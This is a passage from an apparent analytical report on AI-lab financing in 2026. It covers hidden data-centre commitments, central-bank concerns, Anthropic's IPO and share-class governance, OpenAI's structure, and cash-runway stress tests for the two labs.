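Morgan Stanley's forecast, which Minevich cites, is more than double the previous year's total. The Federal Reserve's figure is higher than that forecast, even though it runs only to October. The Federal Reserve's figure includes some private bond sales to large institutions but leaves out another kind of private deal, so the true total may be higher still.

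Of the $3 trillion, the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in leases that companies have signed but that haven't begun. Under American accounting rules, a lease doesn't go on a company's balance sheet until it starts. The other $2 trillion or more consists of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees.

The $3 trillion total is more than the companies owe today, because it counts future lease payments in full and includes guarantees they may never have to pay. A lease that costs $50 billion a year for twenty years adds up to $1 trillion, but at an interest rate of 6% its present value is only about $573 billion. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, called the total a "potential maximum nominal value".

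Zitron reaches about $4.6 trillion by adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments to the $3 trillion total. But a cloud company expects to use the labs' payments to help cover its own leases, so the sum counts some computing capacity twice. It is a reasonable measure of how many promises depend on one another, but a poor estimate of what lenders could lose.

### What central banks have concluded

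Officials have become more worried over the past year. In November 2025, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said the AI boom didn't show the typical risks of the dot-com bubble, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in January 2026 that AI investment was shifting from companies' own cash towards debt, including private credit. The IMF, the European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, raised concerns about hidden AI financing during 2026, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

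The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report included a section on data-centre borrowing for the first time in at least two years. The Fed also surveyed 23 people at banks, investment funds and other financial firms about the main risks to the financial system, and 87% of them named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Barr warned that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

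In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought trouble was now more likely to spread between parts of the financial system. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank also thought the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue. OpenAI's missed target became public within days.

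Neither central bank described a crisis. The Bank of England found that the autumn's market swings had done little damage outside the markets where they began and the British financial system had held up well. The Bank was concerned that a larger shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

### Lessons from the telecoms build-out

The Federal Reserve compares the data-centre boom with the rush to build telephone and internet networks in the late 1990s, and thinks AI investment may soon grow faster than telecoms investment did then. Suppliers' money played a large part in that boom too. By 2000, Lucent, an American maker of network equipment, had promised its customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees.

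One of those customers, Winstar, sold wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment and services. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 after Lucent refused to advance more money, and another company bought most of its business for about $42.5 million. A court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need in order to raise Lucent's sales figures, and ordered Lucent to return about $188 million plus interest.

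Many of the networks outlasted the companies that built them. Global Crossing, which ran undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company then bought a majority stake for $250 million, and the cables continued to carry traffic. The original investors lost nearly everything, but later internet companies could use the networks for far less than it had cost to build them.

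AI's largest backers are much stronger financially than most telecoms companies were. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses, and until this year their cash limited their need to borrow. CoreWeave, the developers of single data centres and the independent labs look more like the telecoms borrowers.

The assets also differ in how long they stay useful. Optical fibre can last for decades, so a cable that nobody needed in 2001 could still be useful in 2010, but an AI chip may be out of date in five or six years. A data centre's buildings and power connections should last much longer than its chips, which gives its lenders some protection that those who lend against chips alone don't have.

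A glut could also benefit labs that rent computing power for short periods, because they could take advantage of lower prices, as internet companies did with cheap fibre. But a lab with a long take-or-pay contract would still owe the old price, and would have to compete with rivals that paid much less.

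## Choosing between a stock market listing and staying private

A lab that has promised to buy computing power for ten years will probably have to raise money several times before the contracts end. A stock market listing makes this easier, because a listed company can sell new shares to almost anyone at a price that investors have already set by trading. In return, the company has to publish its accounts and accept that its owners can sell their shares on any trading day. If a lab is part of a profitable listed company, as Google DeepMind is, the parent company handles the fundraising, financial reporting and shareholders.

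| | Independent private lab | Listed lab | Lab inside a profitable listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may invest | Mostly institutions, suppliers and wealthy people | Almost anyone, including index funds | Almost anyone, but only in the whole parent |
| Disclosure | What the lab chooses to publish, plus leaks | Audited accounts, quarterly results, major events | The parent's accounts, which may not show the lab separately |
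| How often the price is set | When the lab or its investors sell shares | Every trading day | Daily for the parent, never for the lab |
| Ease of selling | The seller must find a buyer and often needs the lab's consent | Seconds, for small amounts | Seconds, for the parent's shares |
| New money in a slump | A negotiation that may fail | A share sale at the market price | The parent's profits, if its managers agree |
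| Control | Founders, directors and investors with negotiated rights | Shareholders, unless special shares outvote them | The parent's managers |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Few shareholders, who often settle privately | Group lawsuits after a fall in price | Shareholders sue the parent |

### What a lab gains and risks by listing

American law largely limits private share sales to institutions and people who have a high income or more than $1 million, not counting their home. A listing removes that limit. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its IPO shares for ordinary individual investors. Index funds, which buy shares in every company in a given index, also become shareholders. They mostly buy from other investors, but their demand supports the price at which the lab can sell more shares.

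In a slump, a listed lab still has to accept a low price for new shares. But a large listed company can often sell them in a day or two, while a private lab may negotiate for months and find no lead investor. Being listed helps less if investors doubt the lab will survive, because news of a big share sale can then push the price down further.

When a listed lab loses a third of its value in a month, lenders, customers and job applicants can see the fall in its daily share price, just as shareholders can. A private lab in the same trouble can keep quoting the valuation from its last funding round.

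Lawsuits become more likely after a listing. People who buy shares in an American IPO can sue if the prospectus, the document describing the company to investors, misstated or left out something important. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Law firms often bring such cases for thousands of shareholders at once after the share price falls sharply. Investors in private companies can also sue for fraud, but there are fewer of them and they have usually examined the company themselves.

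### How Anthropic went public

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. A confidential filing lets a company answer the regulator's questions, or abandon the plan, before its rivals see its accounts. The company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and started these presentations 15 days later, on 10 November.

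Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. Institutions placed orders worth about $400 billion. Big investors often ask for more shares than they want because they expect to get only some of them, so the true demand was probably smaller. Demand was still high enough for Anthropic to increase the offer to 980 million shares and set the price at $83 on 18 November. That price was about 41% above the one in its May funding round and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

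Early reports put the money raised at $107.3 billion, but the final total was $119.5 billion. The difference comes from an option that lets the underwriters, the banks selling the shares, buy up to 15% more at the offer price. They bought all 147 million extra shares, worth $12.2 billion. Anthropic (2026) gave the final figures on 20 November:

| Sale, all at $83 a share | Shares | Amount before fees | Who received the money |
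|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares sold to the public | 24 million | $2.0 billion | Earlier shareholders |
| Private placement | 313 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

Anthropic's IPO was the largest on record, but it still relied partly on the AI industry's suppliers. Seven companies that make chips or rent out computing power (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC) supplied 22% of the new money through a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offer.

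The share price has swung widely since then. The opening trade briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Most of the gain disappeared within about half an hour, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

| Date in 2026 | Price of one share |
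|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) |
| 19 November | $111.50 at the open, $97.17 at the close |
| 20 November | About $88 at the close |
| 24 November | About $82 |
| 1 December | Above $110 |
| 3 December | $123.18 at the highest |

An investor who bought Anthropic shares at the opening price had lost about 26% by 24 November but was in profit nine days later. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, attributes the recovery to Anthropic's entry into a large-company index and to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Neither suggests that investors had become keener on AI companies in general.

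Before the IPO, some investors had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. The latest closing price in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) is $119.68, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion if the number of shares hasn't changed. Anthropic had already sold 7.8% of itself for $117.6 billion by then. It could have raised the same amount by selling only 5.9% at a $2 trillion valuation. The banks didn't necessarily set the price too low, since the shares fell below $83 within a week and buyers might have refused to pay much more during a sell-off.

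### What the prospectus revealed

Outsiders had been guessing at Anthropic's finances for years before it filed for an IPO. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) took figures from the filing in September. Revenue had grown twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, and the company had lost more than $8 billion running the business. It had committed $518 billion to computing power over the next decade, mostly on take-or-pay terms. A month later, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the public version, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. New contracts or a different way of counting could explain the higher figure.

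According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still had $131 billion of it. No comparable document exists for OpenAI. Its investors and creditors can ask for such figures, but everyone else has to piece them together from leaks and suppliers' accounts.

Published accounts can still mislead a hurried reader. Anthropic recorded a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026, while its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. The company had issued notes, a form of debt, that would convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a larger liability for the notes and count the increase as a loss, even though it paid out no cash.

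Profit figures also depend on how profit is defined. Mowshowitz gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, while Pejic compares OpenAI's operating loss with Anthropic's much smaller one. Both can be right, because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees.

A listing also limits what a company can tell favoured investors before everyone else. Before the IPO, Anthropic's executives invited major investors to its headquarters to reassure them about slower revenue growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. Now, when the company gives important information to selected shareholders, an SEC rule requires it to publish that information at the same time.

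Senior staff at a listed company must report their own share dealings within two business days, while outsiders might never learn of such dealings at a private company. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, exercised options on 27 November to buy 830,000 shares at $1.30 each and sold them the same day for $90 to $92, bringing in about $75 million. Many companies forbid insiders to sell for around six months after an IPO, but Rao sold eight days after trading began. The sale doesn't prove that Rao had doubts about the company, since people also sell shares to pay taxes or spread their savings.

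The prospectus must also list the main risks to the business. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list includes its dispute with the Pentagon, the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most AI control problems as ordinary, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

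Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, because a shareholder will struggle to sue over a danger that the prospectus described. A lab therefore has a reason to mention every risk but little reason to say how likely each one is. A donor or regulator trying to judge how dangerous a model is would learn more from the lab's safety test results, which securities law doesn't generally require it to publish.

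### Who controls Anthropic

Before its IPO, Anthropic divided its ordinary shares into five classes (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026; Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
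| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each co-founder also has about 240 million class A shares. Together the seven own roughly 9% of the company but hold 50.1% of the votes, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined. Anthropic warns buyers of class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

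If a majority of the seven co-founders can't agree, their special share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares, so public shareholders could decide the outcome. The special share disappears once the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

The founders' control also makes it easier to raise money. Founders with ordinary shares lose voting power whenever their company sells new ones, so they may put off a sale the company needs. Anthropic's co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. Their claim on its profits would still shrink, as would every other shareholder's.

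The trust exists to protect Anthropic's mission. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. They can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the co-founders decide the other three seats through their share. Four of the five trustee seats are filled, by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

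The prospectus doesn't make clear that a decision to delay or release a model would reach the board. If the trust's four directors wanted to delay a model and the other three wanted to release it, the four would have the majority, and a board can normally dismiss the chief executive. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found no explicit requirement that managers leave such a decision to the directors.

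The trust can also lose its power. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. In October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no clause allowing this in the company's founding document and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public. After reading the later prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the listing has made the trust depend less on outside investors and more on the people it is supposed to check, many of whom own shares that could lose value if Anthropic delayed a model.

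KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes other protections at Anthropic. After the founders' special share disappears, shareholders will elect only about a third of the board each year, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace the board. A board committee, currently with two members, oversees safety and risk. But Anthropic uses an exemption for companies controlled by one holder to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, where Nasdaq normally requires independent directors.

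Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a social purpose against its shareholders' interests. The final price was above the range Anthropic had sought, so any such discount was probably small.

Investors have become used to founders who keep control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand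 special shares, so this doesn't mean that such shares improve a business.

### Does going public hurt research?

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) studies American technology companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, including those that later withdrew. Comparing companies that withdrew with those that went public would be unfair because weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing as a roughly random influence on whether a company went public. Companies withdraw more often when the index falls, and such a fall reveals little about the quality of any one company's research.

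Going public didn't change how many patents companies produced. But over the next five years, later patents cited their work roughly 40% less than if the companies had stayed private. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

Inventors could leave frontier labs for a similar reason. An employee whose shares were hard to sell can become very rich within weeks of an IPO, and then needs the job less. The effect may be weaker at large labs such as Anthropic, which have let staff sell some shares privately for years. Losing a few experienced safety researchers could still matter more than Bernstein's average implies, because labs have far fewer of them than engineers.

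In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and raised investment less when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to news about profits, which suggests that managers were cutting investment to protect their next reported profits.

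Most of the private companies in that study were small businesses with a few owners, many of whom also ran them. An independent frontier lab, by contrast, has outside investors who want a return, and it may need another funding round within a year. The study also measured spending on acquisitions and on assets such as buildings and equipment, rather than on research. It is reasonable evidence that pressure for quarterly profits exists, but a poor guide to how much a lab would cut research spending.

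Neither study includes a company that raised more than $100 billion in its IPO or whose founders kept a permanent majority of the votes. Anthropic's co-founders can ignore shareholders who want higher profits next quarter, but a falling share price is harder to ignore if it causes their researchers to start leaving.

*The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020), by Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, examines why companies now wait longer before listing. In 1996 an American law made it easier for private companies to sell shares across state lines and for investment funds to accept more investors. Ewens and Farre-Mensa found that older startups benefited more than new ones, as expected given that older startups raise larger sums from more distant investors. They also found that founders used their stronger bargaining position to stay private and keep control.

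That explanation fits frontier labs fairly well. Private investors gave OpenAI $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion in May, so neither had to list to grow. Special voting shares weaken the founders' main reason for avoiding an IPO, because they let founders sell stock to the public without giving up control.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and the Chinese labs

OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but later postponed the listing until at least 2027. Pejic argues that OpenAI is now in a "down-round trap" and expects public investors to value it far below the $1.25 trillion it most recently sought from private investors. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, while OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although their accounts aren't fully comparable.

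The strength of that argument depends on Anthropic's share price, which changes daily. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The same multiple would value OpenAI at about $880 billion, close to its valuation in March. By early December, Anthropic's multiple had risen to about 32, which would value OpenAI at roughly $1.27 trillion. Investors would probably insist on a lower multiple for OpenAI because of its losses and its flat revenue in the autumn, so Pejic may well be right. But most of the gap closed in two weeks of trading, and OpenAI doesn't plan to list for months.

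OpenAI's structure could also complicate an IPO. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors, under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. If this structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, an expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement. Anyone relying on the foundation's powers therefore has reason to check whether it keeps them in any negotiations before an IPO.

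SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, listed in June. Its founder, Elon Musk, has special voting shares. An investor who wants a stake in Grok must also take one in the rocket and satellite businesses. Those businesses can support the AI division in a bad year, but heavy AI spending could drain money from them.

Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind has so far provided the strongest finances of the three arrangements. Alphabet's fall in market value this autumn took no cash from the lab. But shareholders can't easily judge the lab's spending, because Alphabet reports much of its shared AI research together with other central costs. Even rich parent companies may eventually need outside money. KSL reported that by late October Meta was considering raising a record $95 billion from shareholders to pay for AI.

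Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each raised roughly $600 million, about 0.5% of what Anthropic raised. Their listings show that a lab can go public while still small, but they are little evidence of whether public investors would supply tens of billions of dollars in a slump.

### Which owners are better for safety?

The best argument for staying private is that a few patient owners can accept a delayed release. Suppose a lab with $17 billion in quarterly revenue postpones a model for safety reasons and loses $850 million in sales. A listed lab would have to report 5% less revenue, and its shares might fall that afternoon. A private lab could explain the decision to its directors and main investors in one meeting. OpenAI's chief executive gave a version of this argument when the company postponed its IPO.

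Private investors aren't always patient. An investor who has tied billions of dollars to a technical milestone puts more direct pressure on a lab than a pension fund that owns a thousandth of it. Private owners are also accountable to fewer people. If they agree to cut safety testing, outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong.

Public disclosure would help most with the financial side of that problem. Quarterly accounts can show that a lab is running short of cash, which is when safety budgets are most at risk. They won't normally show how many researchers test models for dangerous behaviour or how often managers overrule them. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, said outsiders find it hard to judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little.

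A lab's need for new money probably matters more than whether it is listed. A listed lab with plenty of cash and founders who control the votes can withstand a year of disappointed shareholders, while a private lab that must close a round by March has to please whoever is willing to invest. A lab inside a large company has the most secure funding, but its safety staff have to persuade managers who are also responsible for the parent's other businesses.

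### What special shares can and cannot prevent

Special shares are good at stopping outsiders from taking over. A rival or an activist fund could buy every class A share in Anthropic and still lose a vote to the founders. If a safety delay lowers profits, shareholders also can't replace the directors or force the board to sell the company.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its shareholders can sue under Delaware law if the board fails to balance profit with the company's public purpose. Shareholders of a private company must together own at least 2% of its shares to bring such a case, but at a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's IPO price, going public therefore lowered the threshold from about $30 billion of shares to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. Winning would still be hard, because courts generally accept a board's decision if the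 directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and weren't plainly unreasonable. People who own no shares can't bring such a case, even if the company's AI has harmed them.

Share classes can't ensure that the people in control use their powers well. Anthropic's structure protects its co-founders from shareholders who care only about profit, but it would protect them just as much if their own priorities shifted that way. The trust is the main safeguard against such a shift, and the founders helped choose its first members.

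OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows that legal powers can be ineffective in practice. Its nonprofit board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman and did so, but employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back as chief executive four days later. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. An independent review found that the decision resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a concern about safety, but directors acting for safety reasons could have met the same resistance.

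OpenAI has since given its safety committee the explicit power to stop a release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, which should make it easier to resist commercial pressure. But many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. The chief executive or a deputy also makes the initial decision about whether a model is safe enough to release.

Special shares also give a lab's managers no control over people who can stop dealing with the lab. Researchers can resign, customers can switch to a rival, and suppliers can demand payment on the agreed date. If the lab needs new money, investors with no votes can refuse to provide it until the managers change their plans.

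## Testing whether a lab can survive a funding drop

If investors stop investing in a lab, it has to rely on its savings and revenue. A stress test estimates how long it could keep operating. Outsiders can run one on a spreadsheet, although they have to guess some of the figures for a private lab.

### How to run the test

1. Count cash and firm credit. This means bank deposits, investments the lab can sell within days, and loans that lenders have no right to refuse. Leave out computing credit and money that investors have promised only on conditions.
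2. Forecast the cash that customers will pay each month.
3. Separate fixed costs from adjustable ones by asking how soon each payment would stop if managers cancelled it today.
4. Add one-off payments that fall due, such as loan repayments or the first rent on a new data centre.
5. Run the forecast again with weaker revenue and no new capital.

The runway is how long the cash lasts:

*runway in months = cash and firm credit ÷ (monthly cash payments − monthly cash receipts)*

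A lab with $12 billion that pays out $1 billion more each month than it takes in has a runway of 12 months. But this calculation is only right if every month is alike. If the same lab also has to repay a $5 billion loan in the sixth month, its money runs out after seven months. A month-by-month forecast includes such payments, and the runway ends in the first month when the balance falls below zero.

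A lab's revenue can fall faster when its customers pay by use than when they subscribe. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Many of them could cut their spending within days, whereas a subscriber usually pays until the next renewal.

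Some costs are partly fixed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a stress test should count about $3.75 billion as fixed and the rest as adjustable. Anthropic could also lose the capacity in 90 days if SpaceX wanted it back.

Revenue 20% to 30% below plan is a realistic assumption for the second run. OpenAI's shortfall in late November was close to 20%. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, describes a larger shortfall, in which the roughly $50 billion of annualised revenue OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion below a figure it had given investors a month before.

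### Why an operating loss isn't the cash a lab spends

A company's operating loss, the amount by which its operating costs exceed its revenue, can differ from the cash it uses. A lab that pays an engineer in shares records a cost but spends no cash. If it buys $1 billion of servers that it expects to last five years, it pays the full amount now but records only about $200 million of cost each year. Customers who pay in advance also bring in cash before the lab can count it as revenue.

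In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it used but made an operating loss of $693 million, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Third-quarter figures are available for the two largest independent labs, from Anthropic's IPO filing and from OpenAI investor documents that reporters obtained.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
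|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result without stock pay and certain other costs | −$10.9 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| The same as a share of revenue | −109% | 15% |
| Operating result with those costs | −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), which is why the Financial Times reported a loss of about $13.5 billion.

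Anthropic's operating loss includes $2 billion for matching employees' donations, which used no cash in the quarter. The rest of the gap between its two results, about $1 billion, is mostly stock pay. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's $567 million loss because only Anthropic's includes stock pay.

The labs also count revenue differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while OpenAI, on some of its partner sales, counts only the $80 it receives. Anthropic's method makes its sales look larger but doesn't change its profit, so the difference can't explain why one lab loses so much more than the other.

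### How long OpenAI's money could last

If OpenAI's operating loss equalled its cash use, the $15 billion it had reportedly raised by mid-November would cover just over four months. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December the Financial Times still put the amount secured at about $11 billion, which would cover three months.

A better figure for cash use is now available. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure averages about $11 billion a quarter, which is close to the operating loss, so the answer hardly changes.

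OpenAI also has money left from earlier rounds, but it hasn't published its bank balance. The March round was $122 billion, or $87 billion without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. Adding the autumn's $15 billion and subtracting all of this year's expected cash use gives a rough guess of $57 billion at the end of December. This ignores whatever OpenAI had before 2026 and assumes that investors have already paid every unconditional instalment, which they may not have done.

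OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027. Since it expects to use $40 billion of cash, its spending must be about $145 billion. The table shows how that plan would fare if OpenAI raised no new capital.

| OpenAI in 2027 | Revenue | Spending | Cash used | How long $57 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | $105 billion | $145 billion | $40 billion | 17 months |
| Revenue 20% lower | $84 billion | $145 billion | $61 billion | 11 months |
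| Revenue 20% lower, spending cut by 10% | $84 billion | $130.5 billion | $46.5 billion | 15 months |
| Revenue 30% lower | $73.5 billion | $145 billion | $71.5 billion | 10 months |
| Revenue flat at $50 billion | $50 billion | $145 billion | $95 billion | 7 months |

The last case is harsh, because OpenAI would need fewer chips to serve customers if sales stopped growing. To get through the whole year on flat revenue, it would have to cut planned spending by about 26%.

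OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 is ambitious. Its forecast of $35 billion for 2026 implies about $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, so revenue in 2027 would have to be more than double the current rate. Its spending forecasts have also been unreliable. In 2026 it has used about 80% more cash than it expected.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that it will depend heavily on new investors over a longer period. In July it expected to use $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, about as much as fourteen $20 billion funding rounds would raise. It plans to borrow some of the money, but loans are expensive for it because it has no rating from the major credit agencies.

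OpenAI's computing contracts will also cost more per year after 2027, unless OpenAI can cancel some of them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over 2027 through 2030, that would be about $188 billion a year, more than OpenAI seems to plan to spend on everything in 2027.

### Why Anthropic's test looks different

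Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and unused credit on 30 September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its IPO and private placement then added $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $264 billion.

Its commitments are even larger. By early November it had signed $895.4 billion of purchase contracts and leases, nearly all for computing power and related buildings and equipment. It has to pay $69.8 billion within a year of 30 September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. About $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts without a fixed price could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

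Anthropic may never have to pay about $213.8 billion of these commitments, because it can terminate the arrangements or they start only if certain conditions are met. That leaves about $682 billion. Zitron puts the commitments Anthropic can't cancel lower, at just over $435 billion. A cautious test still uses the full payment schedule.

If the first year's $69.8 billion is part of the $447.5 billion, payments will average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Suppose Anthropic also spends $20 billion a year on everything else, including staff. This figure is a guess, equal to about a third of its third-quarter costs excluding stock pay and donations.

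If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat at $68 billion a year, it would use about $22 billion of its savings in the first year and $68 billion a year after that. It would still have around $20 billion at the end of 2030. If revenue fell by 20% and stayed there, the savings would run out in the summer of 2030. With a 30% fall, they would run out only a little earlier, in the spring.

Anthropic could therefore go more than three years without new capital, even after a large fall in sales. But from late 2027 it needs about $136 billion of revenue a year to stop using up its savings, twice what it was earning in the third quarter.

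Anthropic has a reason to accept such large contracts. It told investors that computing power costs significantly more under short-term deals than under its multi-year contracts, and it spent $5 billion on short-term deals in the third quarter. Although short-term deals make a lab less profitable in good times, they let it cut costs quickly in a downturn.

### What a lab can cut

Managers would normally first cut spending that is easy to stop and matters little to the next model. The table lists the cuts in a plausible order, though a lab short of time might have to skip the less damaging ones.

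| Cut | How soon it saves cash | Effect on model development |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, travel and advertising | Weeks | Little at first |
| Free use of the lab's models | Weeks, if the lab can give up or resell the chips | Less feedback from users and fewer future customers |
| Short-term computing contracts | Up to about three months | Fewer experiments, or slower service |
| Side projects and exploratory research | Months | Fewer new methods a year or two later |
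| The next large training run | At once on rented chips, never on chips the lab must pay for anyway | A later or smaller model |
| Core research staff | Months, after severance pay | Projects stop and researchers join rivals |
| Long-term computing contracts | Only if the supplier agrees or a court allows it | Less capacity for years |

Service to paying customers should be cut last, because it brings in the money for everything else. Managers may still be tempted to keep customers by charging less. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, and OpenAI's growth also relied partly on aggressive price cuts.

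Long-term chip contracts limit how much a lab can save by cutting its computing use. A lab already committed to paying for 100,000 chips saves almost nothing by cancelling a training run on them. It can earn money by moving the chips from research to sales if customers want them, but if demand is weak, it may as well keep using them for training. A fall in sales could therefore leave a lab with plenty of chips for research but too little cash for researchers, including those who work on safety.

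Stock pay can also become a cash cost. OpenAI paid its staff $2.6 billion in shares in one quarter. If employees stopped believing the shares would rise and insisted on cash instead, OpenAI would need about $10 billion more cash a year, just when investors were least willing to provide it.

### What happens if the money runs out

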